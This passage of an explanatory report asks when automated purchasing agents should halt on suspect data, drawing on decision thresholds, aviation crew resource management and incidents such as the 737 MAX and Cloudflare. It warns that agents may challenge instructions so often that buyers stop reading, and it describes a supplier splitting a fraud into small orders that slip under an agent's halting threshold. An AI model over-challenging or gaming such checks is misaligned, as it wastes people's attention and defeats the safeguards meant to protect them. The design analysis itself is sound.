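False halts are less frequent when agents make the same errors. If ten agents each wrongly halt 2% of sound runs, and they all halt the same ones, together they stop only 2%. Letting only the ordering agent halt also keeps the rate down, though that agent has to take into account that some upstream doubts may come from the same source.

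### Reversible steps, delay and further evidence

Being able to undo an action lowers L. Suppose a mistaken order costs $5,000 if nobody notices it, but the buyer notices 90% of mistakes within a day and can then cancel for $100. The average loss falls to 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $590, and the threshold rises from 1% to 8.5%, so a single flag no longer justifies holding the order. But if the paying agent can't recover a payment, L remains $5,000 at that step and the same flag still justifies holding the payment.

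A reversible action can also produce information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts that information as part of the value of acting when a user can respond with a correction. The buyer might see the order for 40,000 units and reply that the warehouse is full. This works only if someone looks at the order while it can still be cancelled.

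Delay usually raises H. A pause that costs $50 in the afternoon might cost $300 overnight, if nobody answers until morning and the shops run short. The threshold for a $5,000 loss then rises to 6%, so the agent should carry on after a single flag.

Waiting may also bring new evidence, such as a delivery report the next morning. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the optimal wait before acting on an alarm about a user. The paper also tests a simpler rule that looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, that rule did better than acting on the current probability alone or after a fixed number of alarms.

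### Shaikh's model of asking for help

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, combines several of these factors in a model of an AI agent that can hand its work to a stronger one. A small "junior" model works through a problem in steps and can pass it to a "senior" model at any point. At each step, the software reads signs of uncertainty in the junior's output and updates B, the probability that the junior's final answer will be right. Handing over costs γ, each further step by the junior costs κ, a wrong answer costs L, and the senior is right with probability q. The junior should hand over now, rather than finish alone, when:

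B < q − γ/L + (remaining steps × κ)/L.

The junior's chance of being wrong is 1 − B, so this is the earlier rule, p > H/L, with two additions. Expensive remaining work is a reason to hand over, and an unreliable senior is a reason to carry on. In the purchasing chain, if the buyer answers wrongly 5% of the time and each wrong answer costs $5,000, the threshold for asking rises from 1% to 6%, and a single flag would not be enough to justify asking.

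This formula ignores the chance that the next step will make things clearer. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, and compares it with the formula in a simulation of 40,000 problems. The formula handed over 68% of them, most at the first step, and got 93.4% of the final answers right. The policy that allowed for waiting handed over 40%, cost less and got 96.0% right. But a single fixed threshold, which Shaikh tuned for the simulation, got 95.8% right at the same cost as that policy. A retailer that can tune a fixed threshold may gain little from the more complex policy.

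Shaikh also proves that, at the formula's threshold, poor estimates add at most L times their average error to the cost. The worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong. When 30% of the junior's failures showed the signs of success, accuracy in the simulation fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Handovers also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the junior looked confident in the cases where it most needed help.

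In a small test with real models, the junior solved 62.3% of 257 programming tasks and the senior solved 80.9%. Handing over to the senior partway through raised the junior's result to 74.7% and generated about as much text as the junior working alone. The test covered one pair of models and used a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show whether the full policy works in practice.

The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed. Suspect data would probably increase this overlap, since a stronger model that reads the same false stock count can't see what is in the warehouse either. The ordering agent needs to ask someone who can check the actual stock.

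### Uncertain numbers and attackers

The retailer will rarely know L exactly but may not need to. With H at $50 and p at 4.5%, halting is worthwhile if a mistaken order would cost more than about $1,100. A buyer can usually tell whether a mistaken order for 40,000 units would cost more than that. A loss that could close the business should count for more than its dollar value, and giving L double weight halves the threshold.

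The base rate is harder to estimate. At 1 bad run in 1,000, the retailer would need about 10,000 runs to see ten bad ones, and someone would have to check even the runs that raised no flag. If the real base rate is 1 in 10,000, a flagged run has only a 0.5% chance of bad data, and halting isn't worth it even to avoid a $5,000 loss. If the rate is 1 in 100, the chance is 32%, and halting is worth it even to avoid a $500 loss.

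It may help to separate the estimate from the decision. In a simulated coding task, Vatsa and Eiers used a language model to estimate the probabilities and a standard algorithm to choose the actions. The algorithm's choices were as good as those it made with the true probabilities, and better than the language model's own choices. Similarly, the ordering agent could estimate p, and a simple program could compare it with H/L.

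Past records are a poor guide to the base rate of bad data once an attacker is involved. Bad data may be rare for years and then appear in every order from one supplier. Carefully disguised data also lower the share of bad runs the check catches, and jamming raises the number of needless flags.

An attacker who knows the threshold can exploit it more directly. A dishonest supplier could split one $5,000 fraud into ten false orders that each cost the retailer $500. The threshold for each order is then 10%, so the agent carries on each time it sees a single flag. To prevent this, the agent must add up the possible losses from all orders that depend on the same source and compare the total with the cost of halting them together.

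## Aviation's crew resource management as a precedent

Once its doubt passes the threshold, the ordering agent still has to tell someone who can act on it. Airlines began working on this problem in the late 1970s, after crashes in which a junior crew member voiced a doubt and the captain carried on. Their answer, crew resource management (CRM), trains crews to share information, question decisions and accept questions about their own. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) calls it a cornerstone of aviation safety and notes that the law requires CRM training for pilots and cabin crew.

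### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway in low cloud. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

In the cockpit transcript in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the KLM first officer held the captain back once, by pointing out that they had no air traffic control clearance. The captain told him to ask for it. The tower replied with a route to fly after take-off, which was not permission to take off. The captain opened the throttles while the first officer was still reading the route back. This time the first officer did not object. He ended by radioing that they were "now at take-off", which the controller apparently took to mean the aircraft was waiting in position.

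The tower then told the KLM crew to stand by, just as the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two messages interfered, and the KLM crew heard them through a shrill noise. A few seconds later the Pan Am crew promised to report when they were clear, and KLM's flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither the engineer nor the first officer objected again, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

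The Spanish investigators thought the captain's prestige may have made it hard for his crew to imagine him making such a mistake. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists his emphatic yes among the four failings of his that together were the fundamental cause. It also mentions his growing tension, since Dutch limits on working hours might have forced him to interrupt the flight if they waited much longer.

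The flight engineer was right to doubt, but he asked someone who could see no further through the cloud than he could. The Pan Am crew knew where their aircraft was and could be reached by radio. The ordering agent would make the same mistake if it asked the forecasting agent whether the stock count was right, because the forecasting agent has no information about the stock beyond that count.

### United 173, 1978

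Twenty-one months later, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear came down with a loud thump and a cockpit light failed to confirm that the gear had locked. The crew circled for about an hour, checking the gear and preparing the cabin for a rough landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

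The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recounts the crew's remarks about fuel in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). About 25 minutes before the crash, the first officer asked how much fuel was left and learned that it was 5,000 pounds. The captain then told the flight engineer to plan on another fifteen minutes and to assume 3,000 or 4,000 pounds at landing. The first officer asked, "Fifteen minutes?" The flight engineer said this was not enough and they would run low. He then entered 3,000 pounds on the landing card.

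The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds of fuel a minute, so fifteen more minutes would use 3,300 pounds and leave 1,700, but nobody worked this out aloud. With about 4,000 pounds left, the captain sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin. When he returned, the engineer described the passengers' mood, then said they had about three thousand pounds "and that's it". The captain replied with an instruction about the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on touchdown. When the first officer warned that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why.

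The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to his crew's remarks about it. It also cited the other two men for either not grasping how serious the shortage was or not getting their concern across. The first officer had made several "subtle comments" but did not state his view directly until an engine had failed. Linguists call this "mitigation", where a speaker softens a warning into a question or a hint to avoid giving offence.

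United's manual already told crew members who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately, so that he was aware of the situation and understood it. The crew did report how much fuel remained, but not how many minutes of flight it would allow. If the ordering agent reported only that an order was unusually large, its report would be just as incomplete, because the buyer also needs to know that the warehouse may already hold the goods and that the supplier won't take them back.

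### From a workshop to airline training

After the crash of United 173, the NTSB recommended teaching captains the merits of participative management and teaching other crew members to be assertive. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces CRM in the United States to a 1979 NASA workshop, where researchers attributed the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership.

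United began the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. It resembled a corporate management course, and pilots had to diagnose their own leadership style. Many early courses used games unrelated to flying, such as ranking the supplies needed to survive on the Moon. Some pilots dismissed the training as "charm school".

Later courses dealt more with cockpit work. Airlines taught briefing and decision-making to whole crews, added CRM behaviours to checklists and had crews practise complete flights in a simulator. By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues were presenting CRM as a way to manage errors. Crews try to avoid errors, trap the ones they make and limit the damage from any that get through. Holding the order for 40,000 units before it reaches the supplier would trap an error.

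### Five steps from a question to taking over

CRM courses teach junior crew members to raise a doubt in steps of increasing force. Airlines word the steps differently, and one common version is PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency). The table uses a five-step version, and its middle column gives words the first officer of United 173 could have used.

| Step | On United 173 | In the purchasing chain |
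|---|---|---|
| Ask | "How much fuel will we have when we land?" | The ordering agent asks the forecasting agent which stock count it used and when the counting agent read it. |
| State the concern | "In fifteen minutes we'll be down to 1,700 pounds." | It tells the buyer that the count fell tenfold overnight, although the delivery log shows no goods leaving. |
| Propose an action | "Let's turn in now and finish the cabin on the way." | It proposes holding the order until someone recounts the stock, and gives the time by which the shops need an answer. |
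| Challenge | "Captain, we must land now or the engines will stop." | It tells the buyer that it will not place the order until someone resolves the contradiction. |
| Take over | The first officer takes the controls and flies to the runway. | It withholds the order and passes nothing to the paying agent. |

The steps give a junior pilot options between keeping quiet and seizing the controls. Most doubts end at the first step, when the captain supplies a fact that the first officer lacked. If the doubt remains, the first officer states the consequence and then proposes a plan, rather than repeating the question. On United 173, the first officer asked about the fuel repeatedly but never proposed a plan.

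A crew with little time has to skip steps. The KLM flight engineer had seconds, and the useful word at that point was "stop".

The last step, taking over, is far more drastic in a cockpit than in the chain. Someone always has to fly the aircraft, so a first officer who takes over must immediately do something better, while the ordering agent only has to leave an order unsent. The crew of United 173 burned fuel for as long as they talked, but the agent can hold an order at the first sign of serious doubt and go through the other steps while the order waits, until the shops begin to run out of stock.

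### The two-challenge rule

Many airlines also teach a two-challenge rule. If one pilot challenges the other twice and gets no adequate response, the challenger assumes the other pilot is incapacitated and takes over. The rule is useful when a pilot is conscious but no longer functioning properly, for example after a small stroke. A junior pilot can therefore take over without having to prove that the captain is wrong.

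A version of the rule triggered only by silence would not have helped at Tenerife, where the captain answered the second question confidently and wrongly. On United 173, the captain also replied to the last warning about fuel, but by talking about something else. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how it defines an adequate response.

In the purchasing chain, the retailer could require another agent's answer to include evidence other than the disputed count, such as a delivery record. If the forecasting agent only repeated its request for 40,000 units, the ordering agent would not count that as an answer. The buyer has the authority to release the order, so a plain "go ahead" would be enough if the ordering agent had already shown the buyer the contradiction.

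Software could send two challenges within a second, so the retailer would have to set a minimum wait between them. The second challenge should also go to someone else, such as the buyer if the forecasting agent has failed to explain the count. If neither responds, the ordering agent withholds the order, unless a late order would cost more than a mistaken one.

### The duty to invite a challenge

Assertiveness training puts the burden of speaking up on the junior pilot, but a 1994 NTSB study cites research suggesting that the captain's personality and style strongly influence whether first officers question and assert. CRM training therefore also teaches captains to invite challenge, for example by saying before departure which developments should make the crew abandon the plan. A first officer who later points out one of those developments is following the captain's instruction.

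Crew resource management (CRM) is still a work in progress. Pollitt and colleagues describe a study in which many first officers hesitated to speak up when they did not feel safe doing so. The study concluded that current CRM gives captains too few practical tools for making first officers feel safe to speak up.

The forecasting agent could invite a challenge by sending its reasons with the order and adding a condition, such as "hold this if the delivery log shows no matching fall". The ordering agent would then have permission to object and would know what evidence to look for. The buyer would have to answer within an agreed time.

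Pilots also need protection, because a first officer who challenges a captain may worry about their career. Many airlines promise not to punish staff who report safety problems in good faith. An agent has no career, but its operators decide which results count as good. If the retailer's weekly report lists every held order as a failure, the engineers will probably adjust the agent until it stops holding orders, even when it should. To avoid this, someone has to check after each halt what was in the warehouse, and count the halt as a success if it was correct.

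### What the accident records show

The main source on how often crew members fail to challenge each other's mistakes is the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The category of airlines it covered had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB had investigated 75 of them in depth and blamed the crew at least partly for 37, including United 173. It found 302 errors in those 37 accidents. Seventy of the errors, spread across 31 accidents, were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's mistake.

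In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident, and in another 12 it was a contributing factor. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures to challenge a mistake.

Crews found errors of judgement much harder to challenge than errors of procedure. The study records 28 failures to challenge for 51 tactical decision errors, but only 11 for 73 procedural errors. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were omissions, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. The NTSB suggests that questioning a decision can look like questioning the captain's authority, whereas a forgotten switch is clearly a mistake. It also suggests that when the mistake is a failure to act, there may be no obvious moment to object, so the first officer waits, hoping the captain will act soon.

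Whether a tenfold fall in the stock count is an error is also a matter of judgement. But placing an order is a definite act, so the ordering agent has a more obvious time to object than the first officer does, just before it places the order.

The study has no comparison group of flights on which a first officer spoke up and prevented a crash, so it can't show how often challenges succeed. The NTSB also couldn't tell whether a silent crew member had missed the mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. Assertiveness training helps only in the second case. The retailer's engineers can more easily tell the two apart, because they can read exactly what the agent received and often some of what it wrote before acting.

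Captains were flying the aircraft in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. The NTSB drew no conclusion from this, but it cited a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying. This is some reason to have someone who is not busy carrying out the plan decide whether to halt it.

### Whether the training works

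Researchers usually judge CRM training at four levels: whether trainees like it, whether they learn from it, whether they behave differently afterwards, and whether flying becomes safer. The evidence gets weaker from each level to the next.

*Team training in the skies* (2001), by Salas, Burke and colleagues, reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation. Trainees generally reacted well, learned from the training and changed their behaviour as intended. A 2006 follow-up, *Does crew resource management training work?*, covered 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the review could not establish any effect on safety.

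*Crew resource management training effectiveness*, by O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, combined the results of 16 evaluations. Trainees rated the courses at about 4 out of 5, and the training had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour. Sixteen is a small number for training that airlines around the world have used for decades.

Changes in attitude may not last. When Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first course, acceptance of some basic ideas had slipped, even among pilots who had taken refresher training. A small group at every airline rejected CRM from the start, and remedial courses did little to change their minds. Behaviour is also difficult to measure, because a crew may cooperate well for an examiner and then go back to old habits. Helmreich and colleagues therefore put more trust in observers who ride along on ordinary flights without grading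 anyone. The observers did see better behaviour after CRM training, provided it included simulator practice and refreshers.

Whether CRM has prevented accidents remains unknown. Helmreich and colleagues thought accident rates could never settle the question because crashes are so rare and courses so varied. The death rate among US airline passengers fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88, but the fall began when few airlines had CRM programmes, and aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control were improving at the same time. Twenty-seven years after Helmreich and colleagues wrote, Pollitt and colleagues still find no established effect on safety and few recent attempts to measure one. They also describe complaints that many airlines have reduced CRM to a box-ticking exercise, with reused slides and online courses taken alone.

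A retailer that copies CRM is therefore adopting a well-reasoned practice with good evidence of changed behaviour and no proof of fewer losses.

### How far the comparison holds

The graded steps carry over well to AI agents because they depend on how disruptive each response is, not on anything specific to pilots. The duty to answer also carries over, since an unanswered question leaves an automated chain stuck just as it leaves a first officer unsure. Protection carries over too, but for an AI agent it takes the form of fair scoring.

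Other parts of CRM depend on the cockpit. On United 173, the captain and the flight engineer could both see the fuel gauges, so either could have checked the other's claim. The ordering agent often can't see the figure it doubts, so telling it to speak up achieves little unless the retailer also gives it evidence to check.

Pilots also know each other's jobs, even when they have just met. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together. Airlines rely on standard roles and procedures to let strangers work as a crew. Agents from different companies have no such common training, so the ordering agent may not know which questions the forecasting agent can answer.

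Shared blind spots are a more serious difference. A second pilot is useful because two people rarely miss the same thing for the same reason. At Tenerife, the flight engineer picked up a message whose meaning the captain had missed. People can still share a blind spot, as when all three men on United 173 became absorbed in the landing gear. But Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes. If the forecasting agent finds a tenfold fall plausible, an ordering agent that runs on the same model and reads the same text is likely to agree. The two agents could then go through every step of the table and confidently agree on a wrong number, which is another reason to take the challenge to a person who can check the warehouse.

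CRM grew out of crashes in which junior crew members raised concerns too tentatively, and most of its techniques make speaking up easier. Agents may not have this problem. Asking takes software almost no effort, so an agent might challenge instructions so often that the buyer stops reading. A retailer with such an agent would need to make its challenges rarer and better supported, though an agent that obeys too readily would need the same encouragement as a first officer.

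Recent work on CRM and AI mostly concerns AI systems that assist human pilots. Pollitt and colleagues review proposals to treat such a system as a crew member and to teach pilots when to trust it and how to question and verify its output. One group proposes a full "AI-CRM" framework covering communication, workload and the danger of overreliance on automation. In these proposals, it is mainly the human who challenges the machine. In the purchasing chain, agents also need to challenge buyers, and to challenge each other when no person is present.

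Training methods may transfer more directly. The NTSB suggested in 1994 that one pilot should deliberately make a mistake during a simulator session so the other could practice catching it. It acknowledged that planted errors might teach bad habits but thought the practice was worth the risk. The retailer can do this on a scale that no airline could match. It can plant false counts in some of a thousand orders, run the same orders with and without graded challenges, and compare the losses. This would give it the evidence about outcomes that CRM has lacked for more than forty years.

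## Incident reports: systems that carried on and systems that stopped

The retailer can plant its own false counts, but some of the most useful evidence comes from unplanned failures. Flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting on data from a faulty sensor, and two aircraft crashed. The autopilot on Air France flight 447 stopped when its data became inconsistent, and the crew lost control. Cloudflare's network software stopped because of a bad file, taking websites offline. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error before people called off the operation. No AI agent decided whether to stop or carry on in any of these cases, but each involved a step that acted on data from elsewhere.

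### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had pushed the nose down when it should not have.

MCAS responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules require the control column to become harder to pull back as the angle increases. MCAS meets that rule at high angles by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, in the direction that lowers the nose.

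The bad input came from one angle-of-attack sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) cites the Indonesian investigators' finding that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft and hadn't caught the error. Boeing's installation procedure would have exposed the fault, but the investigators couldn't establish whether mechanics had tested the sensor properly when they installed it.

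MCAS acted on data from one sensor without checking it against the aircraft's second sensor. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show pilots an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the sensors differed, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. It was inactive on about 80% of the fleet, according to a finding cited in Business Jet Traveler.

When a pilot corrected the nose with an electric switch and let go, MCAS reset and, five seconds later, wrongly pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

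An ordering agent could easily have the same flaw. Suppose the buyer cancels the order for 40,000 units but nobody corrects the stock count. The next morning, the forecasting agent calculates the same shortfall and the ordering agent places the same order. The cancellation was evidence that the count might be wrong, so the ordering agent should hold further orders based on that count until someone checks it.

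A US House committee, in *TI Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX March 2020* (2020), criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots could deal with a malfunction when most of them did not know that MCAS existed. According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing's test data showed that one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator.

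The first official remedy also relied on the crew. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered pilots to use a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved when it shouldn't. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days after that.

### The two-sensor rule

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight software before the aircraft could return to service. MCAS can now act only with input from both sensors. If the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, and warning lights show the crew that it is off.

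The 5.5 degrees works like a halting threshold, but it applies to the gap between two readings rather than to a probability. The time condition presumably keeps a brief mismatch from disabling a working system. With only two sensors, the software can't determine which one is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

Several people who commented on the draft rule doubted this. Some wanted Boeing to remove MCAS, and the families of people killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight had fundamental concerns about its design and about what happens when it is unavailable. The FAA replied that in normal flight a 737 MAX should never reach the angles at which MCAS activates. If it reaches them with MCAS off, the pilot doesn't feel the extra resistance in the column but can still push it forward to lower the nose. The agency based this conclusion on analysis, simulation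 and flight tests.

Its reply also contains the more general principle that a system an aircraft needs at all times must keep working after any single failure, while a system it can do without may switch off. The retailer can apply the same test to each agent in its chain by asking what would happen if that agent did nothing until morning.

Comparing sensors fails if both are wrong by about the same amount, but the new software has other limits that would still help. MCAS can act only once each time the sensors show a high angle, and its command is small enough that the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The two flight control computers also check each other and stop erroneous stabilizer commands. The sensor's repair manual now requires an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before flying it again.

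The FAA had also changed what it expected of the crew. It required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. A retailer that relies on its buyer to cancel mistaken orders within an hour still depends on a quick human response.

A retailer could apply the two-sensor rule by comparing the recorded fall in stock with the quantity shipped according to the delivery log. If the two differ by more than a set amount on two successive readings, automatic ordering stops for that product and the buyer receives both figures. A cap on the size of any one order limits the loss when both sources are wrong. MCAS stays off until the aircraft lands and mechanics can repair it, usually within hours, but a retailer can't go without orders indefinitely, so it also needs to decide who will recount the stock and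 by when.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report three years later, after search teams had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

Ice crystals had blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, which are tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three probes, and its computers compare their readings. This normally protects against one faulty probe, but the ice affected several at almost the same time. When the readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic engine power control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection.

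It was correct for the autopilot to stop, because the computers had detected conflicting speed readings but could not determine which was correct, and an autopilot that follows a false speed can fly an aircraft into danger. The aircraft had been cruising steadily, so the crew could have kept it flying for a while by holding the nose and engine power roughly where they were. Correct speeds returned within about a minute.

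Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still stalled when it hit the water less than three minutes later.

The BEA found several reasons why the crew did not understand the problem. The computers had identified the airspeed inconsistency, but the cockpit had no clear display of it. The pilots saw messages about its effects, such as the loss of the autopilot, and had to work out the cause themselves. The two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became very low, then sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

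European regulators had airlines replace the type of probe involved. The BEA recommended training pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display in the cockpit.

For AI agents, the definition of a halt includes giving the reason. On the A330, the reason was available in the computers, but the crew did not get it in a usable form. Crew resource management helps people who are already working together on a flight, but the buyer may be asleep when the ordering agent stops at 2 a.m. If the agent sends only "order failed", the buyer has to reconstruct the night's events before deciding anything. A better message would give the two conflicting figures, list what the agent has already done, and state how long the shops can wait. It would also suggest a safe interim step, such as repeating last week's order.

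### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up pages and blocks attacks. It published a detailed account of its outage the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

The failure passed through a short automated chain. Every five minutes, a database query produced a "feature file", a list of the traits a machine learning model uses to classify requests as coming from a person or a program. Another system sent the file to every machine in the network, where the traffic software loaded it. After engineers changed the database permissions at 11:05 UTC, the query began to return duplicate rows because it did not specify a database, and the file doubled in size.

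The traffic software accepted at most 200 features because it reserved memory for them in advance. It normally used about 60. When the oversized file arrived, the software found that it exceeded the limit. The programmers had written no code to handle that result, so the program crashed, and visitors to many websites got an error page.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the software. The old version, given the same file, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, but other customers noticed nothing. Carrying on with a wrong value did less damage than crashing in this case, so at 13:05 the engineers moved two important services to the old version.

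Either version of the software would have done better to check the new file before replacing the old one, reject it, and send an alert. Each machine had received a working file only minutes earlier and could have kept using it. Websites would have stayed online with slightly outdated bot detection. Bots change quickly, so the old file would have become less useful, but even several hours of weaker detection would have done far less harm than the outage.

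The recovery later that day supports this. At 14:24, the engineers stopped the production of new files and confirmed that an old one worked. They then distributed it by hand and restarted the software. By 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, most traffic was flowing again. The software could have switched to an old file itself at the start.

Rejecting the file would also have made the cause easier to find. An alert from every machine that it had rejected a file with too many features would have pointed engineers to the problem within minutes. Instead, the network kept recovering and failing again, because engineers had changed only part of the database and for a time the query produced good and bad files at random. This pattern made the team suspect an attack, and they grew more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down as well.

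Keeping the last good data works only when a check catches the fault, and a file of normal size with wrong contents would have passed. If nobody sees the alert, the old file can stay in use for weeks. A newly started machine may have no old file. Old data would also be a bigger problem for the retailer, because stock counts go out of date much faster than a list of bot traits.

Restarting caused trouble too. A backlog of login attempts overwhelmed Cloudflare's customer dashboard for most of an hour after the good file was in place, and some services did not recover until 17:06. If the retailer's chain halts overnight and then releases every held order at once, the backlog could overwhelm suppliers in the same way.

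Cloudflare promised to check configuration files its own systems generate as strictly as it checks files from users. This is good advice for a chain of agents within one company, where it is tempting to trust a message just because it came from a colleague's system. Cloudflare also planned to add more switches for turning off individual features and to review how each part of its traffic software behaves after an error. These plans don't prove that it has fixed the problem, and ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

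### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes how an AI error nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. An intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, said that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

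The bad input was a chatbot's answer, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to help write up the answer in the military's usual report format, which apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work.

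Other news outlets disagreed about who made the mistake and who found it. A summary line for The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the analyst, but the article itself attributes it to the chatbot. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, an analyst discovered that AI had generated the report.

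According to the CNN passage in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the analyst's report shortly before the planned operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and had passed on the chatbot's misidentification of the cargo.

By then, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the officials stopped the operation before the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage. The operation wasted flying and staff time, but a boarding could have started a conflict between two nuclear powers.

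The officials found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence. The planners could presumably have requested it earlier, but nothing about the report's format gave them a reason to. If the report had listed the chatbot as the source of the cargo's identification and included the manifest data, someone might have checked the identification before the aircraft took off. An AI agent that planned interceptions from finished reports would have been in the same position as the planners, because the report was well formed and had no visible fault.

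Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive explains what made the officials look again or mentions a specific fix. The military can expect the same check to catch the next error if a rule required the officials to check the evidence before any boarding, but not if one officer happened to feel uneasy. CNN's sources described similar past mistakes, and different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce.

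This is also the least certain of the four cases. CNN relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the report "entirely false", and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The crashes, by contrast, led to long official investigations that used flight recorder data, and Cloudflare published its error messages and a timeline.

### Comparing the four incidents

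| Incident | Evidence that the data were bad | Could someone still undo the action? | State after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | A second sensor, which MCAS did not use | Yes at first, but each new command made it harder | The old MCAS did not stop. Under the new rule, pilots fly an aircraft that is safe without it |
| Air France 447 | Airspeed readings that disagreed | Yes, for a short time after the climb began | A surprised crew had to fly by hand without a clear explanation |
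| Cloudflare | A file above the size limit | Yes, by restoring the old file, though the lost hours were gone | Many websites were offline until engineers stepped in |
| Chinese ship | The intelligence behind the report | Yes, until the boarding began | The ship sailed on |

In all four cases, evidence of the fault existed before the worst harm occurred or could have occurred. The 737 MAX's software did not compare that evidence with its input, and the planners of the boarding looked at it very late, so better detection would have helped in both cases. But the software on the A330 and in Cloudflare's network detected the fault in time, and the harm came from what happened next.

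Under the new Boeing rule, as on Air France 447, software that finds its sensors disagree stops and leaves more of the flying to the crew. Pilots rarely need MCAS, so switching it off hardly changes their task. The A330's autopilot, however, was flying the aircraft, so somebody had to take over within seconds when it stopped. A designer therefore has to consider what a system is doing when it halts, as well as whether its data are bad.

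In the purchasing chain, withholding an order usually resembles the Boeing rule, because the shops can sell their existing stock while the buyer investigates. The agent can then hold the order and send a clear message. Withholding is more like Air France 447 if the shops will open with empty shelves, or if the agent has already cancelled the standing orders. In that case, the agent should have a safe fallback running before it stops, such as a small order the retailer has approved in advance.

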